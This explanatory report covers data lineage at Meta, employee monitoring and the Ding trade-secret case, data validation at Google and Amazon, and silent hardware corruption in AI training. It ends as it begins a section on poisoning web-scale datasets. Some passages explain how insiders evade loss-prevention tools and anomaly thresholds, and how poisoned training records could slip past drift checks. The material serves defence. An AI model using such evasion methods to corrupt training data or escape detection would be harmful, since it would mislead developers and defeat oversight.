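In October 2025 Meta described how it had extended the graph to generative AI, using its AI glasses as an example. A wearer can look at a building and ask what it is. The question may go to Meta's servers along with information from the glasses' camera and sensors, and a language model there produces the answer. Meta might also store some of the interaction data and later use it for training.

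Privacy Probes trace the interaction data through the web servers, and Meta follows it into the warehouse by analysing logs and queries, much as it does for Facebook Dating. Meta also added links at the point where a web server calls a language model. These record what the server sent, what the model returned and which *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's weights) produced the response. Other links connect warehouse tables to training jobs, and training jobs to the checkpoints they produce.

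To join these pieces, Meta uses a shared software library that attaches the same identifying key to related reads and writes. If a job reads a table on one machine and writes its results from another, the shared key links the two events.

Policy Zones uses the links to control training. A job that uses data from the glasses' protected zone starts only if every dataset it requests is permitted for that purpose. If one isn't, engineers have to fix the problem first. Once training starts, labels pass from the data to the job, and from the job to everything it produces, including temporary tables and the finished model. Policy Zones approves or rejects whole datasets without examining each record, like Google's configuration check. Meta lets engineers override the labels a training job inherits, but it doesn't say how often they do this or who reviews it.

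Meta's claim that, with this graph, "we know exactly which systems are involved and which ones aren't" is stronger than its other posts support. Three months earlier, Meta had described the problem of opaque operators, and its example from Facebook Dating includes a flow that matching can't confirm.

### What the map could do against an attacker

Meta built these tools for privacy. In January 2025 it said that lineage could be extended to security, but gave no example. Meta (2025) says that the company's central catalogue of data helps teams find unsecured data and unauthorised access, without describing a case in which this had happened.

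Some of the protection would also apply to data theft. If a dishonest engineer with permission to read labelled messaging records tried to copy them into an unlabelled table, Policy Zones should block the query. An ordinary access list would not stop this, because the engineer already has permission to read the records. The check might also prevent accidents, such as a developer adding sensitive data to a log that hundreds of colleagues can read.

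The engineer would be more likely to succeed with a method that Policy Zones cannot analyse, such as running code in a system that Meta hasn't connected to it, getting someone to approve a false reclassification, or photographing the screen. Access controls determine who can open a dataset. The next section covers them, along with Meta's 2026 exposure of employee data.

Like Google's checks, Policy Zones would not detect poisoned data that carried accurate labels, such as false material fed to Meta through the AI glasses. After such an attack, investigators could use the graph to trace the data to the checkpoints trained on it. They could then use the links between web servers and models to find which products had called those checkpoints.

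### Scale and accuracy

Most of Meta's published figures are about scale. *Unified Lineage System*, a 2025 conference paper by Jacques-Silva, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, describes software that joins lineage records from different parts of the company and lets its users trade precision against recall. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes a version that keeps the lineage graph in memory so that programs, including AI agents, can search it quickly.

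| What Meta counts | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas | More than 100 million | Meta, April 2025 |
| Points and links in the lineage graph | Billions, with over 100 uses | Jacques-Silva and colleagues, 2025 |
| Data flows that Policy Zones analyses in the warehouse | Tens of millions a day | Meta, July 2025 |
| Checks of users' consent | Trillions an hour | Meta, July 2025 |
| Links in the in-memory graph | Billions | Jha and Aydin, June 2026 |

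These numbers show that Meta uses the system widely and that it can run at the company's scale, which many research prototypes could not. They don't measure how often the system is right or whether it misses links that an investigator would need.

Meta says that it tracks the coverage of its lineage and measures the precision and recall of its labels, but neither post gives the results. Meta's posts on Policy Zones also leave out how many forbidden flows it blocks, how many it misses, and how many it has suspended while engineers fix them.

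Small gaps in coverage matter because data often passes through many steps. If the graph records each real link with probability *c*, and the gaps are independent, the chance that it records every link in a path of *n* steps is *cⁿ*.

| Share of links recorded | Path of 5 links | Path of 10 links | Path of 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

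The calculation is only a rough guide because real gaps probably cluster in a few poorly connected systems, likely older and less popular ones. In a line of testimony that the FTC left unredacted, the witness said that to be sure a feature never used certain data, "you kind of need to make your way down the long tail", meaning the systems that people use least.

Meta could test its coverage by planting distinctive records and counting how many of the routes they take appear in the graph. Google could test its own checks with planted records too. Readers could learn more about security from a published result than from the number of links, especially if the testers tried to hide what they were doing.

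### What outside assessors found

The main outside scrutiny comes from Facebook's settlement with the FTC. An order that took effect in 2020 requires the company to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme for 20 years and to have an independent assessor examine it at regular intervals. *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), by Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, explains the assessments. The company chose the consulting firm Protiviti as assessor, with the government's approval.

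Protiviti's first report covered October 2020 to April 2021, around the time of the leaked memo. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* quotes its conclusions. Protiviti found that the main foundations of an effective programme were in place, but that "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial further work and investment. The FTC considered the most serious deficiencies, and the total number of deficiencies, a substantial risk to the public. Its proposed changes included stronger requirements for Meta's data inventory and access controls, and a ban on releasing new products until an assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps.

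Meta replied that the same report had called the programme "appropriately comprehensive", and that an assessor would expect to find room for improvement in a new programme of this size. Both accounts can be true if Protiviti thought the design was sound but the work was unfinished. In a formal response in April 2024, Meta (2024) said it had addressed all of the 2021 findings and that a 2023 assessment had affirmed the programme's design and progress.

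Outsiders can't check much of this. The FTC blacked out most of the details about how Meta manages stored data, and the public version of Meta's response has section headings with almost no text beneath them. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* found similar gaps in the copy of Protiviti's assessment that it obtained under freedom of information law. The first assessment also predates Meta's descriptions of the lineage graph by more than three years. The public documents don't show whether the assessor tested the graph or Policy Zones in the later 2023 assessment, or what error rate either had.

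## Monitoring employees' access to data at Meta and Google

Policy Zones can block a query that would break Meta's rules, but many employees have to read sensitive data to do their jobs. Large firms therefore also monitor what each person does with the data. They do this to guard against *insider threat*, meaning deliberate or accidental harm by someone with legitimate access.

### How firms watch their own staff

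The first control is permission, which a firm usually grants by role, so a chip engineer can open chip designs but not payroll records. For anything else, the engineer must ask the data's owner. Meta (2025) describes using AI agents to help employees find data and request access to it, and other agents to help owners process the requests, with audits to keep the agents within set limits.

Access logs record who opened what, when, from which device and how much they copied. Software can use these logs to build a *baseline*, a description of normal behaviour for one person or for everyone in the same role. Suppose an engineer opens an average of 40 documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 15. A rule set at three standard deviations above the average would raise an alert at 85 documents. A baseline for the whole team also catches unusual kinds of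 access, such as an engineer opening a single payroll file when nobody else on the team ever opens one.

An analyst then has to decide whether the engineer set off the alert by stealing documents or for an innocent reason, such as joining a new project that morning.

*Data loss prevention* tools monitor the channels through which data can leave the firm, such as email attachments, USB drives and uploads to websites. They check for confidentiality labels, hashes of known files or patterns such as credit card numbers, and can log a transfer, warn the employee or block it. They are less reliable at detecting reworked copies, because a new file with a secret document pasted into it has a different hash and may not carry the original's label.

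This monitoring also produces sensitive data, because logs detailed enough to reveal a theft contain a lot of information about the employees being monitored.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its US employees used their computers, in order to train AI rather than to detect theft. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta told staff that its models still performed poorly on basic tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, assured them that the data would be "tightly controlled".

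In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and messages that colleagues in other countries sent to US staff. One employee analysed MCI's log files and concluded that Meta had added the tool to its existing software for preventing data leaks, then stored the data it collected less securely, without encryption. Other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims.

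Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme. In early June Meta strengthened the privacy protections, let some employees request exemptions and allowed everyone to pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time.

On 18 June Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the collected data. Engineers deployed a fix within four hours, but the fix didn't close off access, according to Outlook Business. On 22 June an engineer filed an internal incident report warning that the data was still exposed, and Meta announced it would pause MCI. Quartz (2026) reported that the incident was rated 2 on Meta's severity scale, which runs from 0 (the worst) to 5.

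About 45,000 tables were exposed, according to press reports. Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026) describes internal documents that list full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and data about people and performance. One employee wrote that they and thousands of colleagues had viewed personal tax and medical information on their work computers. MCI could have recorded this information, but the employee's remark doesn't show that the exposed tables contained it.

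On the day it announced the pause, before it had finished investigating, Meta said it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed any data. If Meta logged access to these tables, investigators could list every account that opened them, but the company has not published a count or said how long the tables were open before 18 June. Meta may also find it difficult to tell individual employees what others could have read. It had told staff that it couldn't look up or delete one person's data because it separated the recordings from information identifying the employee.

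In an interview released in July, Bosworth explained more fully that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports him saying that only a handful of people could access the data before that, and that Meta suspected neither an outside intrusion nor foul play. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up* that Meta also admitted the rollout had fallen short of its own privacy review.

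MCI was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has said that it would restart the programme only once it was confident in its data protection controls, and that participation would then be optional. It has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

The most important unknown for judging Meta's defences is whether its lineage graph and Policy Zones covered these tables. Such tools could help prevent the kind of mistake Bosworth described, because a transformed copy should keep the original's restrictions. But Meta's posts about them mostly concern users' data, not employees'. In a post on how users can download their data, Meta (2025) says that warehouse tables "may" use access lists and Privacy Aware Infrastructure's protections, which suggests that not every table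 does. Policy Zones may never have applied to the MCI tables, it may have been in logging mode, or someone may have approved an exception. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the incident can't be counted as a failure of Policy Zones.

### Linwei Ding's year of copying at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software, and the AI models that ran on them, according to the Department of Justice. On 21 May 2022 he began copying that information into a personal Google Cloud account. He copied material about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer.

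According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. A tool that looks for hashes of known files would miss text copied this way. The copying may also have looked like his ordinary work, because The Wire China found that he had kept extensive notes about his job and personal life in the same app since his first day. The destination was a Google service too, although the account was his own.

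According to the indictment, Google had a data loss prevention system that logged certain transfers to and from its network. The table's dates come from the indictment, and its file count is the larger one from the Department of Justice's revised charges of February 2025.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to spring 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account | No known response |
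| 24 November 2023 | Presented his own AI company, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing | Learned of it five weeks later |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China | Detected the upload |
| 4 to 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge at a US office, as if he were there | Found out later from camera footage |
| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator that the files were evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them | Did not yet find the earlier uploads |
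| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the Beijing presentation, cut off his access and searched his past activity |

That final search revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023, so Google's logs had held the evidence for more than a year without anyone acting on it. The alert in December 2023 worked and gave Google a reason to examine the rest of Ding's record, but the investigator seems to have accepted his explanation for three weeks. Google discovered the main theft only after news of a public presentation, which no monitoring of files would have picked up.

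Ding also downloaded the material to his own computer that December, shortly before he left Google. A download from a personal account to a personal computer doesn't have to pass through the employer's network, so Google's best chance to stop the theft was when he first uploaded the material.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that he may have broken his employer's rules but had not stolen trade secrets. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes thousands of stolen pages. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese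 government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The reported fine is $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) but $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

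In the Ding case, prosecutors listed 112 alleged trade secrets, and the jury found 97 of them unproven, according to the defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). A data loss prevention tool has to decide whether a file is sensitive while the employee waits for it to upload, whereas the jurors had an 11-day trial to learn which documents were legally secret.

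### Why the two cases need different controls

Meta had set the wrong permissions on the tables, and nobody has shown that its employees did anything wrong. Monitoring employees' behaviour would have detected little until somebody opened the tables, and even then the system would have treated the access as authorised. A better safeguard is a program that regularly compares how sensitive each table is with how many people can open it. A table of private conversations open to the whole company should fail that comparison on its first day. The program would also have shown Meta's engineers that their fix on 18 June hadn't worked.

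Such a program would have found nothing at Google, because Ding was supposed to have access to much of what he took. Google could have narrowed his permissions, but he needed to read about its supercomputers to build software for them. His suspicious act was moving the information to an account that Google's security staff didn't control.

Both companies' first responses were incomplete. Meta's engineers applied a fix that left the data open for four more days, and Google questioned Ding about one upload without finding the hundreds of earlier ones. Better detection would not have solved either problem, because Meta needed to test its fix from an ordinary employee's account and Google needed to search Ding's full history after the first confirmed upload.

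### How slow copying hides in ordinary work

Ding uploaded an average of about four files per working day over the year, though probably in batches. Four extra documents a day would not trigger the rule described earlier, which has a threshold of 85. If Ding copied from documents he had to read anyway, he may not have opened any more than usual.

Lowering the threshold creates more false alarms. If daily counts follow a bell curve, about 0.135% of them will be more than three standard deviations above average by chance. In a firm with 100,000 employees, that is about 135 false alarms a day from a single rule. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations raises the number to about 2,300.

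Adding up activity over a longer period works better, because random variation partly cancels out while the theft accumulates. Suppose a thief opens *m* extra documents a day and the normal standard deviation is *σ*. After *d* days the thief has opened *md* extra documents, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to *σ*√*d*. The total crosses a threshold of *k* standard deviations when

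*d* = (*kσ* / *m*)²

By then the thief has taken *md* = (*kσ*)² / *m* documents. With *σ* = 15 and *k* = 3, the results are:

| Extra documents per day | Working days until the alert | Documents taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | about 100 |
| 10 | 20 | about 200 |
| 4 | 127 | about 500 |
| 1 | 2,025 | about 2,000 |

A patient thief can therefore steal more without being caught. The calculation also favors the detector, because it assumes that the engineer's normal workload stays the same. In practice, people change projects, and software that keeps updating its baseline can gradually come to treat the copying as normal.

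Counting uploads to personal accounts is more promising than counting documents opened, because most employees should have few reasons to send work files there. But they also use these accounts for payslips, travel bookings and family photographs, so the firm still needs a way to tell what a file contains.

### How accurate the detectors are

Firms rarely publish their insider cases, so researchers often use simulated data. The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University created a widely used collection, which simulates the logins, emails, file activity, web browsing and USB use of employees at fictional organisations. A few of these employees are scripted to act maliciously. In one script, an employee who has never worked late or used a USB drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the organisation.

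Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020), in *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning*, tested detectors on this data. They converted the logs into counts for each person, such as emails sent or files copied per day, week or computer session. They then trained the detectors on labelled examples from some employees and looked for malicious insiders among the rest. At best, they found 85% of the malicious insiders with a false positive rate of 0.78%.

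In a firm of 100,000 people with 10 thieves, those rates would mean finding eight or nine of them and wrongly flagging about 780 colleagues. An analyst could work through that list, but about 99% of the people on it would be innocent. Results at a real firm could easily be worse, because the detectors learned from labelled examples of insiders, which most firms have very few of. A scripted thief who suddenly changes habits is also easier to notice than someone like Ding, who took notes for years and stayed at the company for months after his main uploads.

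*Facade: High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Deep Contextual Anomaly Detection*, by Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 and tested on its own staff's activity. Facade reads logs of document access, database queries and requests to internal services. It scores each action by how poorly it fits the context, including who the employee is and which other people use the same resource. For example, a chip engineer's opening of a document that only the payroll team reads would get a high score.

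Facade is trained only on harmless activity because real incidents are scarce. It learns to distinguish genuine combinations of people and actions from artificial ones that pair one person's context with someone else's action. Kantchelian and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.01% for detecting malicious insiders, and as low as 0.0003% for single actions. They also found that Facade stayed precise for a year after training, even though people at Google constantly change teams and projects.

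At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a check of 100,000 employees would wrongly flag 10 people, compared with 780 at the rate in the simulated test. The two tests used different data and different attacks, so they don't show that Facade is 78 times better. Google's researchers ran the Facade test themselves, and outsiders can't repeat it without Google's private logs.

Because Facade relies on context, it is probably least likely to detect an engineer who plans to sell documents that his own team uses every day, since reading them is normal for him. Facade had been running for about four years when Ding began uploading files, and Google has not said whether the system ever raised an alert about him.

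## Automatic checks for corrupted data at Google and Amazon

Data can also be corrupted by accident, as when a programmer changes what a field means, a server loses an hour of logs, or a software update fills a column with zeros. A conventional program often crashes when it receives bad input, which alerts engineers to the problem, but a training job usually keeps running and produces a worse model. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's tool for catching such faults and lists this tendency to "soldier on" among the main difficulties the company's engineers faced.

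Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) described Amazon's equivalent in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*. Both tools check each new batch of data, such as one day's logs, so that engineers can stop a bad batch before a model trains on it.

### From a schema to an alert

Schelter and colleagues use the example of a video-streaming service that logs what people watch and trains a recommendation system on those logs. An engineer first writes rules for the logs. Every record must have a customer number, each viewing must start before it ends, and the "priority" field may contain only "hi" or "lo". The number of different titles can't exceed the number of films in the catalogue. These rules extend the dataset's schema to cover the values its fields may hold. Schelter and colleagues call them "unit tests" for data, after the short tests programmers write for their code.

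Writing rules for hundreds of columns is tedious, so Amazon's tool can suggest them from a sample. In a trial on Twitter profiles, the tool based its suggestions on 10% of the records, and the researchers checked them against the other 90%. Most held, but its list of permitted languages left out rarer ones such as Turkish and Hungarian. It also suggested a rule that no two users should have posted the same number of tweets. A second program, which predicts from a column's name whether its values should be unique, rejected that rule. The researchers still expect a person to approve each suggestion.

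When a batch arrives, the tool computes summary statistics, such as the number of records, the share of missing values, the average of each numerical column and the frequency of each category. It keeps running totals, so it can usually add a day's records without rereading all the earlier ones.

It can also check whether columns are consistent with each other by training a small model to predict one column from others. In a sample of Amazon's fashion products, such a model predicted the brand from the name, description and two other fields, scoring 99.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall. If a bug attached the wrong brands to products, the score would fall even if each brand remained as common as before.

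The tool then compares the statistics with the schema and earlier batches. If a check fails, the tool issues either a warning, which leaves the data available, or an error, which a team can use to block the batch.

### Measuring how far a batch has moved

To compare the mix of categories in two batches, a program needs a single number for how much the mix has changed. One simple choice, which Google's open-source tool offers, is the largest change in any category's share. Mathematicians call it the L-infinity distance. If *pᵢ* is the share of category *i* in the earlier batch and *qᵢ* is its share in the new one, then

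*d*(*p*, *q*) = maxᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Suppose the streaming service records which device people used:

| Device | Earlier batch | New batch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| Television | 30% | 29% | −1 point |
| Tablet | 10% | 23% | +13 points |

The largest change is 13 percentage points, so the distance is 0.13. The program would raise an alert if the threshold were 0.10, but not if it were 0.15. The change could come from a bug that records some phones as tablets, or from a sale on tablets.

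This distance is easy to explain, but it is insensitive to rare categories. If tablets made up 1% of viewings and a bug deleted every tablet viewing, the distance would be only 0.01. A schema rule requiring every known device to appear in each batch would catch that fault, which is one reason to use both kinds of check.

### Where to set the threshold

In Schelter and colleagues' streaming example, the check issues a warning when the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its previous average, and an error when it is more than four. Lower thresholds catch more problems but raise more false alarms, as in monitoring employees.

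Suppose the service receives an average of 10 million records a day, with a standard deviation of 200,000, and runs 500 checks of this kind on various columns. If the statistics follow a bell curve, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | False alarms from 500 checks | Loss of records needed to trigger an alert on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | about 23 a day | 400,000 (4%) |
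| 3 standard deviations | about 1.4 a day | 600,000 (6%) |
| 4 standard deviations | about 1 a month | 800,000 (8%) |

A team can tolerate one or two false warnings a day, but if each one blocked the data, its models would rarely receive fresh logs. It therefore makes sense to block data only at the stricter threshold, even though this will miss a loss of 7%.

Real data doesn't fit a bell curve neatly. People watch more films at weekends, for example, so a threshold based on all seven days may be too loose on a Tuesday. Amazon's tool lets engineers correct for trends or use their own prediction method.

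### What the firms have reported

Hundreds of product teams at Google used its tool to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day, according to *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. These figures don't measure how accurately the tool detects errors. Google also released an open-source version. When it raises an alert, developers can fix the data, or update the schema if the change is legitimate, such as a new product category, according to the blog post that introduced it (TensorFlow, 2018). The tool also looks for *training/serving skew*, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

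Amazon's evidence is mostly feedback from the tool's users. They told Schelter and colleagues that it had replaced a lot of manual work, such as checking samples for missing values, and that teams supplying data could halt publication when a check failed. Schelter and colleagues don't report the number of teams, faults or false alarms.

They do report some faults in public datasets. When the rule about languages failed on Twitter profiles, they also found a real problem in the data, where some records had "en-gb" and others had "en-GB". On Reddit, they tracked the share of controversial posts on each discussion board and flagged days more than three standard deviations above the previous average. The spikes coincided with large numbers of deleted users, which they took as evidence of trolling.

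There is little public information about what the two firms use internally today, and these accounts are seven or eight years old. Both tools also suit tables better than the free text that language models learn from. If a faulty cleaning program deleted the word "not" from millions of web pages, including the hardware shop's, the number of pages and their average length would barely change. A check on how often common words appear would catch the fault, but only if someone had already added it.

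### When the chip is wrong

Even an error-free batch of data can produce a bad model if the hardware miscalculates. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without an error message, and the software treats the result as correct.

Large training runs are especially vulnerable because they use thousands of chips at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Often, each group of chips works on different examples and calculates a *gradient*, a set of proposed adjustments to the model's weights. The groups then combine their gradients, so a wrong value from one chip can affect the whole model.

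Meta (2025) describes two common results. Sometimes the error produces "not a number", a special value for impossible results, which spreads through later calculations until the cluster halts. Engineers then have to find the chip that started it. In other cases the wrong gradient is an ordinary-looking number, and training appears to make progress for weeks or months without improving the model. Wrong results can also affect finished models in use, where Meta warns that they can bypass privacy and integrity policies.

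### How much harm it does

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Harvard and Amazon obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They trained identical models on these servers and on healthy ones. They made the software fully repeatable, so any difference in the results had to come from the hardware.

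For models trained from scratch, the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training examples, was nearly identical on all the servers, but the weights drifted apart. Most models fine-tuned on faulty servers were about as accurate as those from healthy ones. On one faulty server, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on a question-answering task, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91% for the model from a healthy server. Similar jumps on other servers happened earlier in training, and those models recovered.

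The harm faulty servers do seems to depend heavily on the settings of the training run. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) describes a second experiment by Amazon Web Services researchers, using 12 faulty servers. With cautious settings, the worst final loss was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy server. When the researchers made the model's weights change ten times as fast, five servers gave significantly worse results, and training on one of them broke down completely. Limiting the size of each value in the gradient reduced the harm, but it didn't prevent the "not a number" failures and sometimes made training worse on healthy machines.

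Engineers can't rely on the training loss to reveal corruption, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *TrainSDC*. They simulated faults in small models, and some caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Others affected the calculations that determine which words are relevant to one another. These barely moved the loss when they occurred but left the largest difference at the end of training.

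### How often large training runs are affected

Cosmic rays and similar causes used to flip bits in about one device per million. Meta now finds silent corruption in about one device per thousand, and attributes the increase to denser chips. Figures for training runs come from Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Ma and colleagues cite Google's and Meta's figures from the reports on the Gemini and Llama 3 models. ByteDance's figures come from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Neither of the studies by Amazon's researchers gives a rate.

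| Developer | Training observed | Silent corruption found | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Company's estimate only | One to two weeks |
| Meta | 54 days of Llama 3, on about 16,000 GPUs | 6 interruptions | 9 days, or 3.5 million GPU-hours |
| ByteDance | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents, from 13 faulty GPUs | 1.9 million GPU-hours |

At ByteDance's rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to the other two companies' figures. But the companies counted different things. Meta counted failures that interrupted training, while only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Meta may therefore have had more than the six incidents it counted.

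Silent corruption causes a small share of hardware failures, even by ByteDance's count. It accounted for roughly 1.4% of those in Meta's run, according to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second ByteDance study. It takes up a disproportionate amount of engineers' time because they usually suspect the software first and may spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

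### Testing the machines

Companies can find faulty chips by giving them calculations with known answers. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers all of them every 45 to 60 days. Ripple, another Meta tool, runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside ordinary work and covers the machines in days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious patterns in software errors instead of running tests. For example, it looks for repeated errors from the same processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%.

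The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study tests new servers in several ways, including a short training run whose correct results it already knows. It repeats the tests when a customer returns a server, but not while a server is in the middle of a run lasting several months. Some of the faulty servers in the study were healthy when a customer started using them.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults. About 40% of the faults emerged around a year after deployment, as the circuits aged. Standard tests with artificial calculations missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

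Such tests miss faults because a defective chip may fail only on particular numbers, and not every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong.

### Checking the work itself

A more reliable method is to repeat part of the real job and compare the answers. Google made Gemini's training repeatable so that it could replay a suspicious step, and it set aside machines to look for silent corruption. Google didn't say exactly how it detected the corruption, according to *Silent data corruption*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. For Gemini 2.5, the company used numerical analysis to pick out suspicious steps and then reran them, according to Lei and colleagues.

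Repeating everything would double the cost of training, so ByteDance's system, Aegis, starts with cheaper checks. One of them uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a language model. If *A* and *B* are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**)

The left side multiplies the matrices and adds up each row of the answer. The right side gets the same totals by adding up the rows of *B* first, which takes far less work. For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The right side also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 instead of 41, which would reveal the error.

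AI chips round their numbers heavily to save time, so the two totals rarely match exactly. Ma and colleagues found that such checks couldn't detect corruption reliably. Lei and colleagues got better results by calculating the totals at higher precision, which makes the rounding errors much smaller. Aegis then repeats any suspicious calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the two answers differ.

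Training software already performs some calculations twice to save memory. Aegis compares fingerprints of the two results, and this found 12 of the 18 incidents. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

In a comparison on eight machines that had previously produced errors, Aegis detected all eight, while the manufacturer's tests detected two. The machines had already passed strict tests before they entered service, which puts the manufacturer's tests at a disadvantage. Lei and colleagues also looked for faults that Aegis had missed in normal use by replaying whole training jobs and investigating crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, but acknowledge that both searches may have missed others.

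Once a problem appears, engineers still need to find the chip responsible. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that ByteDance ran 10 times from the same starting point. The loss jumped in six of the runs, but at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally cause a jump at the same step each time. ByteDance's diagnosis system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes of their results at several stages. Engineers can then remove the faulty group of machines and resume training within an hour. The company has used the system in 40 incidents.

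Other developers report similar problems. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes how engineers training a model on AMD's chips traced occasional jumps in the loss to a single GPU. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that hash checks during the models' training caught faulty GPUs and bugs in the developers' own software.

### Why attackers are harder to catch

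Unlike accidental corruption, an attack might be designed to stay below the thresholds. Suppose someone with access to the streaming service's logs wants it to recommend a particular film. They edit 5,000 of the day's 10 million records so that fans of a popular film appear to have watched this one too. The number of records stays the same, every field is valid, and the promoted film's share of viewings rises by only 0.05 percentage points. This is a distance of 0.0005, or 1/200 of the 0.10 threshold.

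An attacker who needs a larger change can make it slowly. If the tool compares each batch with the previous day's, a category could grow by one percentage point a day for a month without triggering an alert. Comparing batches with a fixed reference would catch this, but it would also raise more alarms about genuine changes in what people watch. An engineer who mistook the attack for a genuine change might update the schema to allow it. If the sample from which the tool derived its rules already contained the altered records, the tool would treat them as normal.

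The evaluations of Amazon's and ByteDance's systems covered accidental faults, unusual data and simulated errors, but not attackers trying to avoid detection.

Hardware checks confirm only that a chip calculated correctly from the data it received. Two healthy GPUs that train on the same poisoned record will produce the same gradient, so replaying the calculation will not reveal the poisoning.

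## Web images that change after a dataset is published

The checks at Google and Amazon begin when a batch of data arrives, so they can't show whether somebody replaced the data before then. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested how easily an attacker could replace data in well-known public datasets. The researchers worked at Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence. They found that most of the datasets had no hashes of their images, and that download programs usually ignored the hashes that did exist.

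### Why the images can change

Many image datasets contain the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about five billion web addresses with a caption for each. LAION publishes only the list because the images take up several hundred terabytes, which is expensive to store, and republishing them could infringe copyright or privacy. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images, works the same way, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

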